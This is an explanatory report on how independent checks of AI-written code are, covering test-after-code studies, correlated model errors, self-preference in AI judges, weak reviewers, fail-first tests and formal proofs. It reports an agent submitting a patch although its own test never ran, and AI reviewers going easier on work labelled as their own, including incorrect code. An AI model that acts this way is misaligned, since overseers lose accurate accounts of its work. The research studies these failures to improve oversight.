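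Each model wrote ten solutions to every task, at a setting that makes its answers vary. The researchers kept solutions that ran but gave at least one wrong output. They discarded any that failed more than half of the collection's own tests, because those faults were too easy to find. If several solutions to a task remained, they chose the one that failed the fewest tests. This left faults that show up only in certain cases, like the refund tool's mistake on day 7.

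In one condition, the researchers asked the model for tests in the same conversation where it had written the faulty code, as often happens in vibe coding. In the other, they asked in a new conversation that gave the model only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. The researchers let the models repair tests that wouldn't run, but not change tests to make them pass.

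Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone detected about 25%. The researchers also tried showing the model the description and the faulty code together in a new conversation. Both ways of exposing the code reduced detection for every model:

| Model | Loss when the code appears beside the description | Loss when tests follow the code in one conversation |
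|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 points | 10.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 points | 13.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 points | 17.7 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 points | 7.9 points |

Tests based on both the description and the code detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults on average than tests based on the code alone, a difference that could be due to chance. So if the guest-house owner pastes her sentence about refunds next to the code and asks for tests, the model may still take most of its expected answers from the code.

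Changing the prompts did not solve the problem. Konstantinou and colleagues had the models summarize the code before testing it, reason step by step, or answer a series of questions meant to expose mistakes in their tests. With all three techniques, tests written with the code in view still had an average fault detection rate 13 to 16 points lower than tests written from the description alone. The techniques did no better than showing the models the code with an ordinary prompt. The models wrote many more tests when they answered the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 this way and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set found more faults.

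The number of tests therefore can't explain the result, and neither can coverage, which was above 90% in nearly every condition. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the faults less frequently than the other tests did, yet they detected more of them. Models that could see the code seem to have often chosen an input that triggered the fault and then given the faulty output as the expected answer. The researchers think the quality of the expected answers probably explains the result, though they did not check those answers directly.

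On MBPP, the researchers also tried three weakened versions of each description, which left out details, used vaguer words or changed the sentence structure and formatting. Tests written from these versions still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the original description and the code together. Some models did better with a weakened description than with the original, although not consistently. This is encouraging for an owner who can't write a precise specification. But MBPP consists of well-known basic exercises, so a model can easily guess what a vague sentence means, which it can't do for something like a guest house's refund policy.

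Out of 100 faulty programs, tests written first, from the description, would expose about 25, and tests written after the code would expose about 14. Seeing the code accounts for that difference, but about 75 faulty programs pass either way. Some of them probably pass because the model misunderstood the task again when it wrote the tests, and others because no test used an input that triggers the fault. The study doesn't show how common each cause is, because it did not compare a model's tests of its own code with another model's tests of the same code.

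The detection rates were also low partly because the faults were deliberately hard and the models were mostly small or old. A leading model would probably detect more faults, whether the tests came before or after the code. It is less clear that the gap between the two orders would close, because it did not depend on whether a model used extra reasoning. GPT-5 mini used it and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not, and both had detection rates about 14 points lower when the tests followed the code.

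### Separate programs from one specification

Even when the code is hidden, two models can still make the same mistake separately. Engineers ran into this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions against each other and accepting any output on which they agreed. Nobody would then have to know the right answers, but the method relies on the versions rarely making the same mistake.

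Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In their experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million more inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

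Of the programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If the failures had been unrelated, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, the specification required a check for whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one student measured the angle at one of the points and checked for 0 degrees, but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed this fault to a poor understanding of geometry rather than to the specification, which an earlier project had already debugged. Experience did little to prevent shared faults, since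 the student who had worked most on comparable systems had several in common with others.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the paper, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would not have prevented many of the shared failures.

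AI agents now make it easy to write dozens of versions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the same specification, 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those programs then made no mistakes on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the failures were unrelated.

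Changing the programming language often didn't prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and most of the faulty ones made the same geometric mistake. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. If the points lie almost on a line, the circle through them is enormous, but the smallest circle that contains them is only about as wide as the distance between the outer two.

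Agents from several companies made this mistake, but none of the 11 accepted programs by OpenAI's Codex failed at all. Using a different agent can therefore help, though Ron and colleagues found that it did not reliably remove the shared failures. A few failures occurred because the specification did not say how to compare certain angles, and two reasonable methods gave different answers in borderline cases.

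The experiment also suggests how much voting can help. The researchers formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. This average depends heavily on one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. The other two programs in a group can easily outvote it. Voting can't help when two of the three programs have calculated the wrong circle, because the mistaken majority wins. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

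### Rules that no reviewer knew

Models can at least learn geometry from textbooks, but many programs depend on narrower rules, such as how an industry calculates a fee or when its working day begins. Zietsman (2026) tested whether AI reviewers notice when code breaks such a rule. Each of three small experiments used five short Python programs with one planted bug per program. Every reviewer read every program five times without a specification.

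The bugs in the first experiment were textbook mistakes, such as a leap-year rule that mishandles centuries. Claude found all of them in all 25 readings, even though the code also came from Claude. A reviewer can therefore catch at least some errors in code from its own model family.

The second experiment used bugs that broke professional conventions. At first, notes in the programs stated the correct convention, so Claude only had to compare the code with the notes. Zietsman then replaced the notes with neutral descriptions and repeated the test. Claude still found three bugs in every review and a fourth in four reviews out of five. It never found the fifth, which was in a program that estimated interest rates between two dates by a method that bond traders don't use. In all five reviews, Claude raised concerns about the order of the data instead and said the method was correct.

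The third experiment added reviewers from other companies. The table shows in how many of five readings each reviewer found the bug.

| What the program got wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the natural gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Codes allowed as a patient's main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
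| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Calculation of an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The medical program accepted codes for the external cause of an injury as the main diagnosis, which official coding rules forbid. None of the four reviewers noticed this error in any of their 20 readings, so adding another of these reviewers would have made no difference.

The fuel program swapped the reserve times for jets and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30. Claude missed the swap in all five readings and stated each time that the swapped figures were the official rule. An owner who read any of these reviews would have become more confident in a faulty program. Gemini caught the swap every time, so a model from another company can fill a gap in the first model's knowledge if it happens to know the rule.

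These results come from a handful of bugs that Zietsman planted to test his own hypothesis, and he describes the results as directional evidence only. Two of the four reviewers used models from Anthropic, including Amazon Q, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Small hints in the code also affected the results. Amazon Q found the natural gas bug in all five readings when the code included an unused line that pointed to the problem, but in only two after Zietsman removed that line.

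The wrong fuel reserves were a planted bug, so the experiments don't show that Claude would have written them itself, though its reviews suggest that it might have. The experiments show that reviewers can share a gap in knowledge, but a shared error also requires the model that writes the code to make the mistake.

Zietsman also ran concrete examples of correct behavior against the code, and these caught every bug. He acknowledges that the comparison was unfair because whoever chose the examples knew where the bugs were. He thinks the problem is worst for rules that exist only in an unpublished internal policy, which no public experiment can test properly. The guest-house owner's refund policy is such a rule, but she can write it down.

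### How similar are the errors of different models?

Broader measurements suggest that shared gaps are common, though most of these measurements come from multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. In a set of answers from 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

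Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. But accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

The researchers then used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever its own answer was the same. It underrated more accurate models because it marked a right answer as wrong when its own answer was different. A code reviewer without a specification may likewise approve a shared mistake or object to correct code.

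Any measure of similarity has to allow for chance, because two accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

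Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of the questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. For two equally accurate models, this equals the correlation *r* in the formula for two checks. The researchers' version also distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for the probability each model assigned to each option.

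Goel and colleagues examined the mistakes of 130 models, comparing each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. The researchers could not establish why, although the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

The researchers also asked nine models to grade answers that other models had written in their own words. The graders favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%.

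Two models' mistakes can be more correlated even as the models miss fewer of the same defects, because better models make fewer mistakes overall. In an invented example, two older models each miss 30% of defects, and their misses have a correlation of 0.2, so both miss 13.2% of defects. Two newer models each miss only 10%, with a correlation of 0.6, so both miss 6.4%. The owner is better off with the newer pair, but the second model in that pair catches a smaller share of what the first one misses. When one of the newer models misses a defect, the other also misses it 64% of the time, compared with 44% for the older models.

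Results from multiple-choice questions may also carry over poorly to code, where there are many more ways to be wrong. *Tests as Prompt* (Cui, 2025) found that 19 models building small web applications all made the same seven types of errors. But types as broad as "a text on the page doesn't match" show little about whether two models would make the same mistake in the same place.

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence. In a comparison of faulty solutions to programming problems, models' errors clustered tightly, while people's were spread out. Three models also wrote 50 tests for each problem from its description. Many of the tests were invalid, and the valid ones often caught fewer than 60% of known wrong solutions. The models' own programs passed these tests easily, and on problems with official tests, they scored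 substantially better on the model-written tests than on the official ones.

More tests don't necessarily make up for this, because similar tests tend to catch the same errors. Ma and colleagues estimate the number of unrelated tests that *n* similar ones are worth as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the average correlation between the tests. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of exposing a certain defect. Twenty unrelated tests would expose it with a probability of 88%. With a correlation of 0.1, the same 20 tests are worth only about 7, and the probability falls to 52%. A hundred such tests raise it to 62%, and no number of them gets it past about 65%. In the researchers' own trials with randomly chosen inputs, detection also leveled off well before it reached 100%, even though a correct program had supplied all the expected answers.

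### Do models go easy on their own code?

A model might also approve its own faulty code because it prefers its own work. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested this by showing models two solutions to the same exercise without revealing who had written them. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's in 75% of pairs. Gemini and DeepSeek chose Claude's solution in 63% and 64% of the same pairs, so Claude appeared to favor itself somewhat.

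Much of this self-preference was a preference for code with explanatory notes. When only one of the two solutions had a note describing what it did, Claude picked that one 84% of the time. After the researchers removed these style differences, they found no significant self-preference. DeepSeek, which writes terse code, preferred the other model's solution in every comparison.

Telling a model that the work is its own can have a larger effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate selections of story requirements. These selections carry no trace of a model's writing style, and without labels, the models' preference for their own disappeared. When the selections were labeled, the models scored those marked as their own higher and those marked as another model's lower, regardless of which model had made them.

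Two other studies found this kind of leniency with code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judged the same work more favorably when the conversation implied that they had produced it, and that the effect was strongest for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models graded answers against a list of criteria and, on programming problems, favored their own answers more when they recognized them. An owner who tells a coding model to check its work in the same conversation therefore has two problems, because the faulty code is in view and the model can tell that the code is its own.

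A model can still find many of its own errors. CriticGPT's critiques of ChatGPT's mistakes compared well with human ones, although both models came from GPT-4. Comments by OpenAI's current reviewer often lead to edits in code written by the company's own agent. CrossAudit's comparison of reviewers also does not show that models favor code from their own company.

Many errors are slips that a model doesn't repeat every time. Konstantinou and colleagues included a task in their experiment if at least one of ten solutions was faulty, so a model may have solved some of those tasks correctly in its other attempts. A model that makes a slip while writing code can catch it on a second reading, especially if it tries a specific input. The `>` in the refund tool is such a slip. A current model given the owner's sentence would probably catch it, even if the same model had written the line. But rereading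 the code would not reveal a bylaw that the model had never encountered.

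## What makes a check independent of the model that wrote the code?

A check is independent if it doesn't tend to go wrong in the same places as the model that wrote the code. That depends largely on where the check gets its information. The table compares four remedies against three causes of shared errors, starting with the remedy that changes the source of evidence least.

| Remedy | Copying from the code | Misreading the request | Missing fact |
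|---|---|---|---|
| New session that sees only the request | Prevented | Remains | Remains |
| Model from another company | Prevented only if the code is hidden | Less likely | Less likely |
| Running the program, with answers from a model | Less likely if the test must first fail on the old version | Remains | Remains |
| Expected answer from outside any model | Prevented | Prevented in the cases covered | Prevented if the source knows the fact |

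### A new session

The easiest remedy is to open a new session and ask for tests based only on the request. In an experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, this raised fault detection from about 14% to about 25%. The new session must have access to neither the earlier conversation nor the code files. Many coding agents work inside the project folder, where they can open the code even if nobody mentions it.

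A new session adds less independence to a review, because the reviewer still has to read the code, including any misleading comments. But the reviewer no longer sees the conversation in which the model wrote the program, and this may reduce the leniency that models show towards work they believe is their own.

### A model from another company

A model from another company may have learned a rule that the first model didn't, as Gemini had with the fuel reserves, or it may read an ambiguous request differently. Neither is guaranteed. All four reviewers in Zietsman's panel missed the medical coding bug, and CrossAudit's reviewer missed most defective programs.

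Some programmers find the combination very useful. In *Using AI to write better code more slowly*, Lawson (2026) describes having Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor's Bugbot each look for bugs in a change, then having an agent investigate their findings and discard the false alarms. He reports finding more bugs than he cares to fix, with almost no false alarms. Dong's pooled readings raised more false alarms than a single model did, but Dong counted every serious objection and had no second stage to investigate them. Lawson gives no counts, and he can judge the findings himself, unlike someone who cannot read the code.

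Several models can also each write the program, but then somebody has to choose among the results. An obvious way is to pick the version that most of the models agree on. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) tested this in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, using ten small open models from five families. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, and the researchers compared ways of picking a shortlist of ten from the resulting hundred. A problem counted as solved if at least one shortlisted program passed the tests.

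| Shortlist of ten programs | Defects4J (525 bugs to repair) | LiveCodeBench (454 problems) | HumanEval-Java (164 bugs to repair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the best single model | 112 | 155 | 122 |
| Most similar to the other programs | 25 | 103 | 69 |
| One from each model | 97 | 169 | 123 |
| Chosen to differ from one another | 164 | 160 | 127 |
| Limit: any of the hundred programs | 205 | 185 | 141 |

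On Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects, the ten models together could repair 83% more bugs than the best of them alone. Choosing among their programs by similarity lost nearly all of that gain. The models often wrote similar wrong programs, so this method passed over a correct one that few of them had found. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call this the popularity trap.

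The diversity method starts with the programs that are most and least similar to the rest, then repeatedly adds the one that differs most from those already chosen. It reached 80% of the limit on Defects4J. On LiveCodeBench, though, taking one program from each model worked better.

The researchers also tried all 45 possible pairs of models. When each model contributed half of the shortlist, 17 pairs did worse on Defects4J than the better model in the pair did alone. With the diversity method, every pair did better than its better model alone on all three collections. Adding a second model can therefore make results worse if the outputs are combined without care.

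The comparison is somewhat biased against agreement. Ten programs chosen for their similarity may be near-copies, which would give far fewer than ten independent chances of a correct program. The method also compared the programs' text rather than their outputs, so it doesn't contradict Ron and colleagues' finding that a majority vote on outputs reduces failures.

A diverse shortlist also doesn't show which programs are correct. In this study, existing tests identified the programs that worked. An owner with ten different refund tools would still have to know that the right refund on day 7 is 200. She could, however, run the same bookings through all ten and check the cases where they disagree, such as when some refund 200 on day 7 and others refund 100.

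### Weak reviewers and unchecked evidence

Running a program shows what it does, which a reviewer who only reads the code can get wrong. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this kind of evidence helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's work.

They collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve reported problems in ten open-source Python projects. Each attempt should have produced a patch, a change to the existing code. Official tests, hidden from the agent, showed that 101 attempts were defective. In 76 of these, the patch left out something it needed, in nine it broke something that used to work, and in 16 the agent changed no code.

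Six older or smaller models then reviewed the attempts. Each could accept a patch, reject it or answer "uncertain", and the majority of five votes decided. Guo and colleagues measured recall (which they call the catch rate) and the false alarm rate (over-rejection).

One request concerned the web framework Django. It has a search option that asks whether a field is empty, and the option was supposed to accept only the values true and false. GPT-5.4 added this check, shortened here:

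```
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError
```

It means that Django should report an error if the supplied value is neither true nor false. Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so Django still accepts a 1, even though the code looks right. GPT-5.4 had written a test to check that 1 causes an error. The test would have exposed the mistake, but the agent's attempts to run it failed for technical reasons, and the agent submitted the patch anyway.

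At first, Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest reviewer, received only the request and the patch, and it voted to accept all five times. It also accepted the eight other patches with omissions among the 32 attempts the researchers used to design their experiment. A patch shows what has changed, so omissions are hard to spot in it.

The researchers then gave the reviewers an organized report on each patch that listed the requirements, the changed passages, possible omissions and warning signs. Nobody had checked whether the warnings were right. The report on the Django patch mentioned that the new check might behave surprisingly with 0 and 1, and Llama now rejected the patch.

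But correct patches got warnings too, and Llama rejected about three quarters of the acceptable patches written by GPT-5.4. GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defective patches in the design set but rejected 86% of the acceptable ones. On a separate set of 61 patches that were all correct, three reviewers accepted only 12, 5 and 7. The reports made the reviewers more likely to reject patches without making them much better at telling good patches from bad ones.

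### Tests that must first fail

Guo and colleagues next built a system that gathers evidence by running code and needs no official tests. It goes through four steps and stops as soon as one of them gives a verdict:

1. If the agent changed no code, reject.
2. If an automatic inspection finds an error that the patch caused, reject.
3. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro write a test from the request and the patch, and run it on the old code. Discard the test unless it fails there because the requested behavior is missing. Then run it on the patched code, and accept the patch if the test passes or reject it if the test fails.
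4. If there is still no verdict, ask Llama-3.1-8B to review the evidence, and leave the patch undecided if its answer is "uncertain".

The third step discards any test that passes on the old code, because such a test can't show that the patch added what the user asked for. Another Django patch, for example, fixed inconsistent access permissions on uploaded files. A file that had first gone through temporary storage could end up with the setting 600 (only its owner can read it), so the patch made 644 (everyone on the system can read it) the default for all uploads. Gemini's test uploaded a file through temporary storage and checked that its setting was 644. On the old code the setting was 600, so the test failed for the reason given in the request, and the system kept the test. The test passed on the patched code, and the system correctly accepted the patch.

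The rule would also have helped with the refund tool. Suppose the owner complains that guests who cancel 7 days ahead get too little, and an agent changes the code. If a test's expected answer were copied from the old code, it would be 100, and the system would discard the test because it passes on the old version. The system would keep a test that expects 200, since it fails on the old version.

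The rule can't be applied to the first version of a program, since there is no earlier version for a test to fail on. It also doesn't stop a model from copying a mistake from the new code into its test. Guo and colleagues looked for this in their design set, but found no test that passed on the agent's patch and failed on the official solution. Tests that Gemini wrote without seeing the patch did worse than those it wrote after seeing it, whereas Konstantinou and colleagues had found that seeing the code made tests worse. The programs in the Konstantinou study were short, and it may be harder to write a working test for a large project without knowing which part has changed.

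The complete system did badly. On 121 further attempts by GPT-5.4, its catch rate was 76% and its over-rejection 66%. The reported rates work out to these numbers:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 defective attempts | 68 | 15 | 6 |
| 32 acceptable patches | 21 | 4 | 7 |

An overseer who relied on this system would have received 19 patches marked acceptable, 15 of them defective. Of the attempts it reached a verdict on, the system rejected 82% of the defective ones and 84% of the acceptable ones, so its verdicts were practically useless for telling the two apart.

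The first three steps settled only 36 attempts and left 85 to the last step, Llama, which accounted for 19 of the 21 acceptable patches that the system rejected. The generated tests were better evidence, but only when they failed. When a test that had failed on the old code also failed on the patched code, the patch was defective 82% of the time. When the test passed, the patch was acceptable 30% of the time, about the same rate as among all attempts that changed any code, so a pass added almost no information. The 82% and 30% figures for the tests are each based on roughly 20 patches at most.

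Some of the tests checked too little. In one Django case, the test covered only part of the required behavior, so it passed on a patch that the official tests rejected. Others were too strict, and one of them failed on the official solution as well as on the agent's patch. Running a test more carefully fixes neither problem, because in both cases the model's interpretation of the required behavior was wrong.

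When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the patches and the tests, the system gave similar results over 59 attempts, with a catch rate of 80% and an over-rejection rate of 67%. This is weak evidence about whether tests from another company's model would have worked better, because the tasks were different and Llama again made many of the decisions.

Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 review 60 of the attempts with tools for searching the project and running code. Despite having these tools, it used fewer than one command per attempt on average, and it reached a verdict on only about half of the attempts. It was wrong in 36% of its verdicts on GPT-5.4's work, compared with 46% for the four-step system on the same sample.

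### Answers from outside any model

The same reviewers did far better when Guo and colleagues gave them the results of the official tests. The projects' developers had written these tests, so the expected answers came from people who knew what they wanted the code to do. The table compares the two kinds of evidence, in percentages, on 122 attempts that the researchers had not used to design the experiment.

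| Reviewer | Unchecked report: catch | Unchecked report: over-rejection | Official results: catch | Official results: over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 75 | 98 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 69 | 66 | 96 | 9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43 | 44 | 91 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51 | 41 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 19 | 90 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69 | 62 | 100 | 0 |

Five of the six reviewers improved on both measures, and GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 judged every attempt correctly. A model's size (the number in most of the names, in billions of parameters) was a poor guide to how well it reviewed. Llama, the smallest, did better with official results than Qwen-2.5-72B, which is nine times as large.

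These scores are less impressive than they look because the official tests also determined which attempts counted as defective. The reviewers were in effect given the right answer and only had to read it. Guo and colleagues present the result as an upper limit on what a weak reviewer could do with decisive evidence, not as a practical method.

Some AI reviewers still misread test results. The researchers examined 198 votes by Qwen-2.5-72B to reject an acceptable patch, and 173 of them contradicted the model's own evidence. In one, the model wrote that the official tests had failed but quoted two lines stating that they had passed. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend acting on a clear test result automatically, without asking a small model to interpret it. An owner who gets both a test result and a model's summary of it should likewise trust the result over the summary.

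She has no official tests, but she can write down some expected answers herself, such as that a guest who paid 200 and cancels 7 days ahead gets 200 back. Because that answer comes from her, no model has copied it from faulty code or based it on a misreading of her request. This only covers the cases she writes down, and her answer may be wrong if she doesn't know about the bylaw on tourist tax.

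A general rule from outside the model can also make a large difference. Anthropic tested this on 21 known logic bugs, which are places where software breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 searched for each bug twice, once with only the source code and once with the rule as well. A bug counted as found if the model produced an input on which the faulty and repaired versions of the software gave different results.

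| Method | Model had to infer the rule | Researchers supplied the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Step-by-step argument that the code is correct | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Running the program on many varied inputs | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The model and the code were the same in both columns, so the improvement came from the rule. But the researchers gave the model the exact rule that the bug broke, which also showed it where to look. An owner who writes twenty rules in advance doesn't know which of them, if any, her program breaks.

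Newer models need less of this help. With only the source code, Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs by code review. Memory may have contributed, because Claude Opus 5 and later models could recall at least eight of the ten bugs that had been public since 2024 or earlier. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Mythos 5.2 found five and the much older Opus 4.5 found one, according to Help Net Security.

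A model can also have the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it. The Vagabond Research blog post *The Bug That Shipped* describes 3,000 trials in which five leading models wrote code prone to ten common kinds of failure and then reviewed it. They caught the critical failures 13% of the time.

In one task, the program had to contact another service and try again if it got no answer. The models made it wait one second before the first retry, then two, then four. Every copy of the program waits the same amounts of time, so after a breakdown, thousands of them can contact the service at the same moments and overload it again. When the models reviewed this code, they found its logic sound. When the author asked what would happen if 1,000 copies did this at once, they all explained the failure and recommended adding random variation to the waits.

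Guo and colleagues saw the same effect when they removed one piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches. Llama caught one of the 15 with the unchecked report, and all 15 when the report also named the missing piece.

The question about 1,000 copies required some technical knowledge, but many useful questions don't. The owner could ask what happens if a guest moves a booking to a later date and then cancels, or if two people book the last room at the same moment. But she can only ask about situations that occur to her, and the business people in Virk and Liu's study found omissions hardest to notice.

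### What a proof leaves open

Tests cover only the cases somebody chose, while a mathematical proof can cover every possible case. In formal verification, somebody states a property in a precise logical language and constructs a proof that the code has it. A program called a proof checker then verifies every step. This used to take experts years. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use.

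According to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, Claude turned existing tests into mathematical statements and proved that 239 entry points to these libraries would not cause failures under the stated conditions. A separate tool, Rocq, checked the proofs, which came to about 180 million lines. The work also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with nearly 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

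A proof checker doesn't depend on the honesty or skill of the model that wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model will have to try again. The checker also works very differently from the model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the statistical workings of AI models with the strict logical rules of Lean, the checker used for the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Programmers have written the core of Lean in several programming languages, so that one version can expose a bug in another. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that separately written versions can still share bugs, but this is far stronger protection than a second opinion from a similar model.

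For the refund rule, the property could be written like this, where *d* is the number of days and *p* the amount paid:

for every *d* and *p*: if *d* ≥ 7, then refund = *p*; otherwise refund = *p* / 2

Nobody can prove this for the faulty tool, because it is false when *d* is 7. Once `>` is changed to `>=`, a single proof covers every number of days and every amount.

A model could also take the property from the faulty code and write *d* > 7. The checker would then correctly accept the proof, because the code does what the property states. The checker also can't determine whether *d* should count calendar dates or periods of 24 hours. And a proof like those for the 123 libraries would not catch the wrong refund on day 7, since a tool that pays 100 instead of 200 doesn't crash.

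A proof therefore settles whether the code has the stated property, but not whether that property is what the user wanted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right specification and assumptions is increasingly the difficult part. They work for a verification company, but Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, likewise notes that somebody must first define how an application should behave, and that even a verified application may behave in ways its designers did not anticipate.

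The formal property is also in a language the owner probably can't read. If a model translates it into ordinary words, she has to trust the translation. A mistranslation could turn *d* > 7 back into "at least 7 days", and she would approve a property that preserves the defect.

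## Can people who cannot read code act on critiques and test results?

Even a correct critique or an accurate test result helps the guest-house owner only if she acts on it. Suppose a critic model generates a comment that guests who cancel exactly 7 days ahead get half their money back. She has to notice the comment, understand it and judge whether it is true. Then she has to ask for the right repair and confirm that it worked. If she fails at any of these steps, the defect can stay in the tool.

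Searches of recent research turned up no study that gave non-programmers a critic model or AI-written tests and then counted the defects that remained. The business people in Virk and Liu's study were non-programmers, but they judged only explanations. In the other experiments, the owner's stand-ins range from students with basic Python to professional developers, and all of them can look at the code when a report confuses them. The owner would probably do worse than they did at steps that require reading code, but she might do better at steps that require knowing what the program is for.

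### Where people lose a hidden defect

Dissanayake and colleagues studied how far people get in this process. Of their 36 participants, six described themselves as beginners in Python, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. Each had a coding agent write six small functions, such as one that adds up members' charges and another that merges overlapping class times. Two of the functions were correct, two had an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail, and two had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants had to pass the checks before submitting their work, but the researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could reread the requirements, run the code on their own inputs, question the agent and edit the code.

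This gave 71 usable cases with a silent defect, which ended as follows:

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Examined a specific risk, but an unrelated one | 5 |
| Got a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect, but did not repair it | 4 |
| Repaired the defect | 28 |

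In 43 of the cases the defect remained, most often because the participant had made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. Of the 28 repairs, 26 followed a check of a specific requirement. In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this error, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

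Thinking of a charge and an equal refund takes some knowledge of billing but no knowledge of Python, which is mildly encouraging for the owner. Programming skill still mattered. Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginners' figure comes from only six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

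The task people found hardest closely resembles the refund rule. The program was supposed to merge class times that overlapped, but it also merged classes that ran back to back, because the agent had written `<=` ("at most") where `<` ("less than") belonged. Only a test in which one class ended exactly when the next began would expose the defect. One participant in 12 caught it, and the participants' average confidence in the finished work was 4.08 out of 5.

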